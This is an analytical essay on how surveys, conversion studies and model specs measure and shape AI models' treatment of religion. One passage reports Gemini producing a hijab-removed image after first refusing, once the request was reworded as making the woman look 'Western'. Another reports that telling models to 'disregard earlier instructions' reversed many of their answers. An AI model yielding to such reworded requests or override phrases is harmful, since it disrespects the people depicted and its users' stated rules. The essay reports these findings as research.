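An even-handed score isn't always desirable. The paper prints GPT 5.4's reply to a Protestant who wants to become a Jehovah's Witness (rated 2) beside its reply to a Protestant who wants to become an Orthodox Christian (rated 5). Both replies advise patience, but the first also warns of strong pressure to conform and the shunning of former members. A user deciding whether to join would want to know about shunning. To treat both moves identically, the model would have to omit this warning or find an equally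 serious one about Orthodoxy. The researchers accept that some asymmetries may reflect real differences, such as how open a religion is to new members, and take no position on which asymmetries count as bias.

### Agnosticism as both encouraged and disfavoured

Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* reports that models endorsed agnosticism most often (70% of cases), ahead of the Bahá'í faith (63%) and Catholicism (61%). But the study itself lists agnosticism among the three least favoured affiliations. Both can be true if the newspaper's percentages count encouraging replies to people who want to join, while the study's ranking subtracts support for leaving.

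The next table shows how, with invented ratings for ten replies of each kind.

| Request | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Encouraging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become agnostic | 0 | 3 | 7 | 70% | 4.7 |
| Stop being agnostic | 0 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 4.9 |
| Become Catholic | 0 | 4 | 6 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Stop being Catholic | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 4.0 |

Replies about joining are most encouraging for agnosticism, at 4.7, but replies about leaving it score 4.9, a difference of −0.2, compared with +0.6 for Catholicism. The paper likewise reports that models actively support both joining and leaving non-theist positions, whereas they support joining the Catholic Church and are neutral about leaving it.

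The explanation fits agnosticism but not all of the newspaper's figures. The paper reports that models are 67% less likely to encourage joining the Jehovah's Witnesses than joining the Catholic Church, based on an odds ratio. If 61% of replies encourage joining the Catholic Church, the odds are 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.56. Reducing these odds by 67% gives 0.52, or 34% of replies, but Christianity Daily reports 3.1%. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations or different thresholds for encouragement, so the newspaper's percentages are best treated as approximate until someone recomputes them from the ratings.

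The Economist placed most models well on the secular side of the World Values Survey map, but models in the conversion study were 17% less likely to support joining atheism than joining Catholicism, and 103% more likely to support leaving it. The two projects used different sets of models, so this is not a direct test, but it shows how easily one could wrongly infer from a secular survey profile that models steer users towards atheism.

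### What the model judges measured

Both studies use a model judge to score thousands of replies. For the everyday questions, the researchers report no comparison between Gemini's scores and human ones, and they list the judge's reliability as a subject for future work.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the judge missed some mentions. A user who has made many mistakes in the past year asks what to do, and GPT-5.4's reply ends by suggesting a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or trusted mentor. The judge's instructions give a score of 1 for a passing mention in a list of options, but the paper presents this reply as a 0. The definition is also unclear about meditation, which ordinary advice about stress often recommends. The paper's main text counts meditation as a religious practice, but the judge's instructions do not mention it.

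These problems probably do not overturn the main result. Even if the judge missed half of all mentions, the true rate would be about 17%, still a small minority of replies. The problems matter more for comparing models, because a model that habitually writes "spiritual advisor" could score lower than one that writes "pastor" when giving the same advice.

The conversion study checked its judge, GPT 5.4, against six people from the research group, who rated 28 replies. The judge's ratings agreed with their consensus at 0.90, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and were within one point in 88% of comparisons.

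The agreement is partly a result of how the researchers chose the 28 replies. They took four from each of the seven ratings, so extreme replies were much more common than in the full data. Agreement of this kind is roughly

σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²),

where σ_t² is how much the replies really differ and σ_e² is the variance of the disagreement. Seven equally common ratings have a variance of 4, so an agreement of 0.90 implies a disagreement variance of about 0.44. If ratings in the full data have a standard deviation of one point, the same judge would agree with people at only 1 / 1.44 = 0.69.

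Random disagreement of this size largely averages out over 13 replies, but a systematic bias does not. If GPT 5.4 tended to rate identical wording as more encouraging when the destination was Catholicism, every model it judged would appear to prefer Catholicism. Twenty-eight replies over 14 destinations provide about two for each, far too few to rule this out. Running the judge on replies with the religions' names blanked out or swapped would help test for this.

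There is some evidence that GPT 5.4, used as a judge, differs systematically from human raters on one model. The paper reports that GPT 5.4 rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies 0.8 points more encouraging than people did. It attributes this to replies that suggested combining two religions, which people rated as encouraging and GPT 5.4 rated as discouraging. But that would make GPT 5.4's ratings lower than people's, not higher, so either the sign or the explanation is wrong.

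The researchers also told the judge at the start of its instructions that it was evaluating a reply "for bias", then asked it to consider whether the reply favoured either belief system. Its ratings could therefore reflect both how encouraging a reply was and how biased it seemed. The researchers acknowledge that the human raters had bias in mind too, so the raters' agreement with the judge doesn't remove this problem. Contreras found that model judges can agree with a model's self-description where people do not, which is another reason to keep human raters in such studies.

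These tests would be narrow even with a perfect judge. Each conversation is a single message that gives no information about the user beyond their stated affiliation. CEFE-AI said in its press release that the pattern could influence conversion rates at scale, but the researchers did not measure whether any reply changed a person's decision.

### A cleric's ruling on a medicine

Suppose a Muslim woman writes: "My imam says I should stop my heparin injections because they come from pigs. Do I have to follow his ruling?" Heparin prevents blood clots and usually comes from pig intestines. Stopping it without a replacement can be dangerous. Many Muslim jurists permit such a medicine when a patient needs it and has no suitable alternative, though they differ on the details. Some patients can take a synthetic drug instead.

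A good reply has to be accurate about the tradition, respectful of the woman and her faith, and medically safe. The table applies these standards to four possible replies.

| Reply | Accurate | Respectful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your imam knows your religion, so follow his ruling." | No, it hides the disagreement among jurists | Partly, it defers to the imam but gives her nothing to decide with | No |
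| "Medical decisions should rest on science, not religion." | No, it implies that Islam forbids the medicine | No | Yes, if she accepts it |
| "Islam allows all medicines, so your imam is wrong." | No, it overstates the permission | No | Yes, if she accepts it |
| "Don't stop before you speak to your doctor. Many jurists permit this medicine when it is needed. Ask whether a synthetic one would suit you, and tell your imam what the doctor says." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

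The woman's health depends partly on the religious content of the reply. If the model dismisses her question, she may decide it doesn't understand her religion and stop the injections anyway. The last reply gives her a way to stay safe that she can accept as a Muslim.

A model's rating of the importance of God does not show which of these replies it would write. A model that answers 10 might defer to the imam, and one that answers 1 might dismiss religion, but either could know the jurists' reasoning well and reply with tact. Answering "never" on the prayer item reflects the fact that the model is software and has no bearing on what it would say about heparin. The item on whether religious authorities should interpret the laws concerns democracy, not private medical decisions.

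The closest survey item is the statement that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. A model that agrees might be more likely to write the first reply, and one that disagrees, the second. But both could write the last reply, which depends on noticing that the religious ruling and the medical advice may not conflict. At best, the item might predict which mistake a model tends to make, but not whether it makes one.

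If a priest tells a Catholic woman to return to a violent husband, a safe reply from a model helps her find protection. It can also accurately add that Catholic canon law allows a spouse to leave when the other puts them in serious danger. A model that states strong religious devotion may still be unable to provide this information.

Language models can get a religious tradition wrong even when the request is simple. Richardson (2026), in *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, asked Claude for statements by various religions about AI, and found some of them not quite right and others wrong. TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* mentions a Catholic "priest GPT" that approved of baptising babies in Gatorade, although Catholic baptism requires water. These anecdotes show that even a chatbot built to sound religious can make such errors, but not how often they occur.

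Respect also covers believers who are not part of the conversation. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds* describes tests in which The Guardian asked chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok complied, but both refused to remove a dress. Gemini refused at first but produced a picture without the hijab when asked to make the woman look more "Western". Claude, which has no image editor, said it would not remove the hijab in any case. These systems differ in how their rules treat clothing, nudity and consent, and a religiosity survey has no items on those subjects.

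Accuracy, safety and respect each need their own evidence. Scholars of the tradition can check accuracy and say where their colleagues disagree, doctors can check safety, and believers can judge whether a reply respects them. It is better to report the three scores separately, because in a single average a high score for respect could offset a low one for safety.

A religious user's cleric may also see the chatbot's reply. In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of a pastor whose church member often brings him an AI-generated answer to discuss. A cleric who sees the answer may correct a mistake about doctrine, but a user who never mentions the chatbot to anyone has no such check.

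### When the user states a faith

The woman in the example reveals her religion by mentioning her imam. Few studies vary this information systematically. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* leaves to future work the question of whether models adapt when the prompt indicates that the user is religious.

The conversion study varies the user's stated religion, but its published averages don't isolate the effect of that religion. The figure for joining the Catholic Church combines replies to lifelong Sunnis, Jews, atheists and others. Changing the stated religion also changes the conversion the user is considering, since leaving Islam for Catholicism is a different step from leaving one Protestant church for another.

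An opinion column in The Blaze describes a simpler test. An experimenter began prompts with "As a Christian" and observed what changed inside the model. According to the column, one otherwise inactive part of the model responded the same way whether the prompt asked about lying or asked for a description of a sofa. It made words such as "God" and "prayer" more likely, as well as absolute words such as "always" and "never". The account is second-hand and concerns one model. If the effect is common, a user who states her faith may get answers that sound more religious and more certain but show no better knowledge of her tradition. Extra certainty makes an answer worse when jurists disagree on the question.

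How well a model seems to serve religious users also depends on the standard used to judge it. Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, scored 36 models on support for human flourishing in its *FAI Insights Report* (2026), first by a general standard and then by a Christian one. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 models fell least under the Christian standard, while scores for all of Anthropic's models fell significantly. In the conversion study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 differentiated least between religions among the six models that the researchers examined closely. These results are compatible, because a model can treat 14 affiliations evenly and still give advice that falls short of one affiliation's standard.

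A cleaner experiment would keep the request fixed and add only a sentence about the user's religion. The heparin question can be asked without mentioning the imam: "I have learned that my injections come from pigs. Should I stop them?" The user would say she is Muslim in one version and Jewish, Hindu or atheist in others, and in one she would not mention religion. The religious parts of the reply should change, since Jewish law mainly restricts eating pork, and a Hindu vegetarian may object to any animal product. Every reply should warn the user not to stop the injections before speaking to a doctor.

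## What survey scores can tell those who choose an alignment target

Developers decide how a model treats religion, whether they write a rule about it or leave it to the training data. A survey score can enter that decision through an argument with five steps:

1. Language models score as more secular than the public.
2. The score reflects a real lean in the models.
3. The lean affects users.
4. A model should match the public on religion.
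5. So developers should retrain their models to be less secular.

The first three steps are empirical claims that research can support or refute, but the fourth is a value judgement that no survey can establish. The conclusion also depends on an unstated empirical claim that retraining would correct the lean without causing worse problems.

### From a secular score to retraining

Whether models score as more secular depends on the questionnaire. The models The Economist tested scored as mostly secular, but the Emory researchers placed most of theirs in religious groups. A defender of the argument can narrow the claim to recent models that answer World Values Survey questions in English. The narrower claim has better support, but it is about an axis that measures more than religion.

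The objection to the second step is that an accurate answer can look secular, as "never" does on the prayer item. A defender of that step can drop the item. If a model's answers still favor science over religion across several wordings and both option orders, then its answers to such questions have a stable lean. Few published scores come from tests this thorough.

The third step is weaker, because survey answers have predicted models' replies poorly, and models did not favour atheism in the conversion study. The best defence of this step is that models seldom mentioned religion when they answered everyday moral questions. But that evidence comes from the models' replies, so anyone who relies on it doesn't need the survey. It also doesn't show that leaving religion out changed what any user believed or did.

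Even if all three empirical claims are true, matching the public may be the wrong aim. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* includes the question "How old is the universe?" After the researchers reduced people's ratings to yes or no, the expectation that an answer would refer to religion averaged 0.65 out of 1. GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years and cited physical measurements, and the researchers treat the lack of creation narratives as an omission. Many scientists and many believers would consider the answer complete.

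Someone who wants models to match public opinion can limit that goal to questions that evidence doesn't settle, where a company's own preferences have no obvious claim to override the public's. This position is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which questions those are, and people disagree about whether God's existence is one of them. Many believers and atheists regard it as a matter of fact on which the other side is mistaken, while others think no evidence could decide it.

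### Which respondents a model resembles

Matching a model to public opinion also requires choosing which public to match. Most comparisons use a national average, but Shankar, S P and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, looked for the individual survey respondents whose answers were closest to a model's. They used three Pew surveys on religion and identity, with 29,999 respondents in India, 10,390 in East Asia, and 13,122 in South and Southeast Asia.

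The researchers put the questions in English to ten small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They took next-token readings over several paraphrases and kept the most frequent answer to each question. For a model's answers *A* and a respondent's answers *B* to *n* questions, the distance is

d = (1/n) Σ δ(Aᵢ, Bᵢ),

where δ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. So a distance of 0.3 means that they differ on 30% of the questions. Shankar and colleagues then described each model by the most common religion, age group, education and so on among its nearest respondents, using the nearest 1,000 in India and the nearest 100 elsewhere.

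In India, most models' opinions were closest to those of a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44 in the rural north. The nearest respondents were mainly Muslim in Indonesia and Malaysia, and mainly Buddhist in Cambodia, Sri Lanka, Singapore, Japan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Shankar and colleagues consider the models' opinions largely appropriate to each country but worry that such uniform profiles could marginalise minority views.

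Some respondents will always be nearest to a model, even if it fits everyone badly. Calling them its match is misleading if they differ from it on half of the questions. The match also depends on who took the survey. If 80% of a sample is Hindu and a model's answers have no relation to religion, about 800 of its nearest 1,000 respondents will still be Hindu. To find out whether the model resembles Hindus in particular, one has to compare their share of the nearest respondents with their share of the whole sample.

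Shankar and colleagues recognise this problem. They attribute the models' closer match with women in Vietnam to the larger number of women in that sample, and they warn against applying a profile beyond the survey it came from. The South Korean result is more informative. The respondents nearest to the models were mainly Buddhist, even though most Koreans in the survey had no religion, so something in the answers must have favoured Buddhists. It need not be Buddhist belief, since the method weights every question equally and treats "very important" as no closer to "somewhat important" than to "not at all important".

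The profile may not describe a common kind of respondent. Suppose the nearest 100 people are 35 urban men, 20 rural men, 10 urban women and 35 rural women. Most are men and most live in rural areas, so the profile is a rural man, but only 20 of the 100 are rural men.

Even if a survey correctly identifies the group a model resembles, developers still have to choose which group it should resemble. If a model resembles Korean Buddhists, one developer might train it towards the larger, unaffiliated group, while another might leave it alone because most Korean software already reflects the majority. Both would accept the survey result, and their disagreement would be about how far a model should represent a minority.

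### Whether a secular default is neutral

The opposite argument is that developers should keep the secular default, because models leave religion out of most replies, leaving it out favours nobody, and a model should favour nobody. The claim about what models do is empirical, and the claim that they should favour nobody is a value judgement. The claim that omission favours nobody is partly both, because researchers have to decide what counts as favouring someone before they can measure it.

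Models encouraged people considering some religions more than people considering others, which counts against the empirical claim. Its defenders can reply that those users had raised religion themselves, whereas the claim is about replies to people who had not. In those replies, models rarely mentioned religion, which supports the claim. Its defenders would still have to accept that the unequal replies about conversion may need correcting.

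The claim that omission favours nobody is the most contested. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* objects that "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality". A reply that suggests a grieving user see a therapist or a friend, but not a rabbi or a priest, directs her towards some sources of help and away from others. The best defence of omission is that believers and nonbelievers can both use a therapist, and a believer who wants a rabbi can ask about one or already knows where to go.

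That answer works better for grief than for the Muslim patient's question about heparin, since purely medical advice may be less useful to her than to an atheist with the same illness. Researchers could measure this difference by asking patients of several faiths and of none to rate the same advice. The researchers would learn whether the advice is equally useful to each group, but not whether neutrality should mean equal usefulness.

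The principle that a model should favour nobody also has to allow for fair but unequal replies, such as the warning about shunning among Jehovah's Witnesses. Its defenders can ask the model to apply the same standard of evidence to every group, rather than to encourage conversion to each equally. The model would then mention serious, well-documented risks of joining any group, even if this discouraged some conversions more than others.

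Neutrality may not be enough as an alignment target, because a model that refused every question about religion would treat all faiths alike but help none of their members. A low survey score can't settle the dispute, because a critic may read it as hostility to religion, while a defender may read it as an honest answer from software.

### Four targets for a divided public

Developers have options besides matching the public or keeping the secular default. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people with different values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in one reply. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A model could also decline to state a religious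 view, which none of the three types covers.

In a hypothetical survey, 60% of the public answer yes to "Should God be important in a person's life?" and 40% answer no. The question says "a person's life" to avoid asking a model about a life of its own. A user then asks a chatbot nearly the same question, "Should God be important in my life?"

| Target | What the model would say | How to test it |
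|---|---|---|
| Match the public's distribution | "Yes" in about 60 of 100 separate conversations and "no" in about 40 | Repeat the closed question in both option orders and compare the shares with the public's |
| Present the range of reasonable views | In every conversation, why many people say yes and why many say no | People who hold each view rate whether the reply includes it and describes it fairly |
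| Adapt to the user's faith | An answer in Catholic terms for a Catholic and in humanist terms for a humanist | Change only the stated faith, and have members of each tradition rate the replies |
| Decline to state a religious view | "I don't take a side on this, but I can explain how different traditions approach it" | Count the replies that take a side, including when users insist, and check that the model still answers questions about religion |

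Only the first target has a test that resembles a religiosity survey. It is also the strangest for the individual user, who gets a firm yes or no that depends on chance and might get the opposite tomorrow. If users resemble the public and the model answers at random in the right proportions, it agrees with

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of them. A model that always said yes would agree with 60%. So a developer who wants to please as many users as possible should not match the distribution, and one who does match it has to accept less agreement for the sake of representing the minority.

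The 60/40 split may also not match any actual community. If 90% of people in one country say yes and 30% in another of the same size do, the combined figure is 60%. A model that matches it is too secular for the first country and too religious for the second. Distribution matching makes more sense for simulating a survey, where the researcher wants the whole spread of answers, than for advising one person.

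Presenting the range of views avoids this lottery, but someone has to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Both answers in the example have enough popular support. In most countries, a Bahá'í answer might have too few supporters to pass the population test, even though it would matter to a user with a Bahá'í spouse. Surveys of people are useful for finding views that a developer might otherwise overlook, but they don't determine how much space each view should get in a reply.

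A model adapting to the user's faith can adopt its vocabulary without its opinions, which a quick reading would miss. Shankar and colleagues instructed two Llama 3.2 models to answer the Indian survey as members of different religions. When the models explained their answers as Muslims, they used Arabic greetings and honorifics, but their opinions hardly moved towards those of Muslim respondents. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. A rater would still need to check whether the reply contains reasoning that a Muslim would recognise.

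Successful adaptation has its own risks. A Catholic who has begun to doubt may not want an answer that assumes she accepts Church teaching, and a model that infers a user's religion from her name may be wrong. The developer also has to choose what the model does when a user doesn't state a faith. It could ask, present several views, or give a secular answer, and the last choice brings back the dispute over neutrality.

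To be useful, a model that declines to take sides should still be able to explain a Catholic argument for prayer or a Buddhist objection to a creator God. A test that only counts refusals to take sides would give full marks to a model that declines and then ends the conversation.

A developer can combine these targets. A model could decline to state a view of its own, describe the main positions, and answer from a Catholic perspective if the user asks for one. On a forced-choice survey, such a model might answer yes 60% of the time, 5% of the time or always. None of these scores would show whether it behaved as its developer intended.

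### When survey answers become training data

If developers do want to change a score, the most direct method is to train the model on survey answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They selected 104 American opinion poll questions on which the most common answer among Evangelical Protestants fell on the opposite side of the scale from the most common answer among all other respondents. These questions need not be about religion, because the polls also cover subjects such as politics, health and family life.

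The researchers trained models on 52 of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and kept the other 52 out of the training data. They made eleven versions of the data, raising the share of examples with Evangelical answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples used the other group's answer.

They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. Four then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both, in either order. DPO makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and GRPO has the model produce several answers and rewards those that match a target.

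To see which group a trained model resembled, Liu, Xu and colleagues calculated

agreement = n_E / (n_E + n_O),

where n_E and n_O are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the Evangelical answer and the other group's answer. If 60% of the training examples are Evangelical and the agreement is 75%, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The table gives the average amplification over the five training methods and the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%.

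| Model | 52 questions in training | 52 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +11.6 | −4.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.1 | −4.2 |

A model that always gave the larger group's answer would have an average amplification of 25 points, so on the trained questions the models went about halfway from a proportional result to complete agreement with the larger group. Training also moved agreement on the other questions towards the larger group, but the figures there are negative because agreement stayed closer to an even split than it was in the training data.

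Some amplification is expected because the researchers recorded only each model's most probable option. A model that had learned a 60/40 mixture perfectly would give the Evangelical answer a 60% probability on every trained question, so that answer would be recorded every time. But amplification persisted when the researchers used the full probabilities, so the recording method can't be the whole explanation. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data.

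Training on balanced data did not guarantee balanced answers to new questions. After supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture, Llama agreed with Evangelicals on 50% of the trained questions and 63% of the new ones, while Qwen agreed on 48% and 36%. Each set had only about 50 questions, so the choice of questions may explain part of these gaps.

Training on each group's most common answer also makes the groups look further apart than they are. Suppose 55% of Evangelicals and 45% of everyone else say yes to a question. Every Evangelical example then says yes and every other example says no, so a mixture with 60% Evangelical examples contains 60% yes answers. In a real crowd with the same mixture, the share would be

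0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%.

A developer may also struggle to undo the training. In tests with Democratic and Republican answers, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed Llama's lean, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data left most of the lean in place. With some starting leans, training that included GRPO could not restore an even split at any mixture.

Two models with the same survey score can also differ in how easily a user can change their answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer. Among Llama models that were neutral after both training stages, this reversed 58% of the answers that had matched the party they slightly favoured. Among models that started with a clear partisan lean and ended up neutral, it reversed only 5% to 7%.

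The effects can spread to other models. The researchers used the trained models to answer 5,000 questions from each of three sources, including a set of school mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on the answers. Although none of the questions required an opinion, the smaller models picked up some of the original models' leanings. The transfer was strongest from models trained on the Evangelical comparison. A company that trains a model on a survey to make it more religious could therefore also influence later models trained on that model's output.

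None of these tests included a conversation with a religious user. The researchers ran three established tests of social bias, which include questions about religion, but the results did not consistently follow the mixture of opinions in the training data. A developer who trains a model on the God question can probably raise its score on that question, but the score then mainly shows whether the training worked. To find out what else changed, she needs to test the model on requests that were not in the training.

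### Two cases for changing how models treat religion

Kim and colleagues, whose experiments raised three models' stated belief in God, relate their results to pluralistic alignment. They argue that current training constrains models' attitudes to God, even though religious belief is widespread and diverse, and may make models worse at representing people's values.

The modified models' closer match with American survey answers supports at most one kind of pluralism. A model that moves towards the average American distribution may represent Americans as a group more accurately without getting better at explaining Hinduism or adapting to a Sikh user, and Kim and colleagues tested neither ability. They also accept that further tests are needed to show whether a model's claims of consciousness cause the other changes.

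Their discussion of the supernatural shows why matching people can't be the only principle. They accept that suppressing belief in witches or werewolves might be appropriate, but they expect disagreement about where to draw the line. Whoever draws it has to decide which common human beliefs a model should reflect, and a belief's popularity doesn't settle that.

Kim and colleagues warn that a model's claims to be conscious can reinforce some users' delusions. They ask developers to prevent such claims while preserving harmless beliefs, but they do not offer their interventions as a remedy either. A developer could accept their aim and still choose a model that states no religious beliefs but discusses them well.

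*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* examines written replies instead of survey answers, so it doesn't rely on the uncertain inference from scores to behaviour. Its researchers say they don't want to decide which values models should hold, and they don't interpret their results as evidence of hostility to religion. They recommend that a model treat religious help as one option, ask whether the user wants a religious perspective, or suggest clergy, prayer or scripture where relevant. They also warn against assuming that a user is religious or adding religion to every answer.

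This position is closest to presenting a range of views and adapting on request. It still depends on a value judgement, because the researchers use what people expect as a standard for what a model should offer. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a developer has followed the advice, because a model could score perfectly by ending every reply with "or talk to your pastor", even when the user is Hindu or an atheist.

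### What developers' written rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out the rules that each company wants its models to follow. Researchers examined both documents in 2026 for *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* and reported that they barely mention religion. The researchers infer that the models' silence about religion is probably an unintended result of training, and they argue that developers should adopt explicit policies.

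A general rule can cover religion without naming it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults that users can change. For the 60/40 question, this rule most naturally leads to a reply that presents several views and takes no side. It doesn't settle whether a reply about grief should mention a priest when the user hasn't brought up religion.

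OpenAI's rules on defaults also affect how a model may adapt to a user's faith. The April 2025 version distinguishes user-level defaults, which a user can override only explicitly, from guidelines, which context or the user's history can also override. If objectivity is a user-level default, a Muslim user who wants an answer that takes Islam as true has to ask for one. The model's tone and choice of examples could change as soon as she mentions her mosque, if guidelines govern them. A policy on religion could state which of these changes OpenAI intends.

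Written rules allow a more direct test than a survey does. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a system that turns the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and has language models judge whether replies from 16 models comply. GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but less often with rules about political manipulation and regulated advice. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but the same may not hold for religious ones.

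Compliance scores are also harder to interpret when the rules change. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the rules significantly better than its best system of the previous May. It acknowledged that changes to the rules might explain some of the improvement but attributed most of it to better training. Testing both models against both versions of the rules can separate the two effects.

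A developer could use the same approach for religion. The rule might be "If a user asks whether God should matter to them, describe the main views fairly and take no side unless they request a particular perspective." Test prompts would include the plain question, the same question from a Catholic and from an atheist, and a demand for a one-word answer. Human raters from several traditions would check the model judges' ratings.

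People could still dispute the rule even if the model followed it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Religious and non-religious groups can argue with a published sentence about how a model should discuss God far more easily than they can argue with an average survey score of 4.58.
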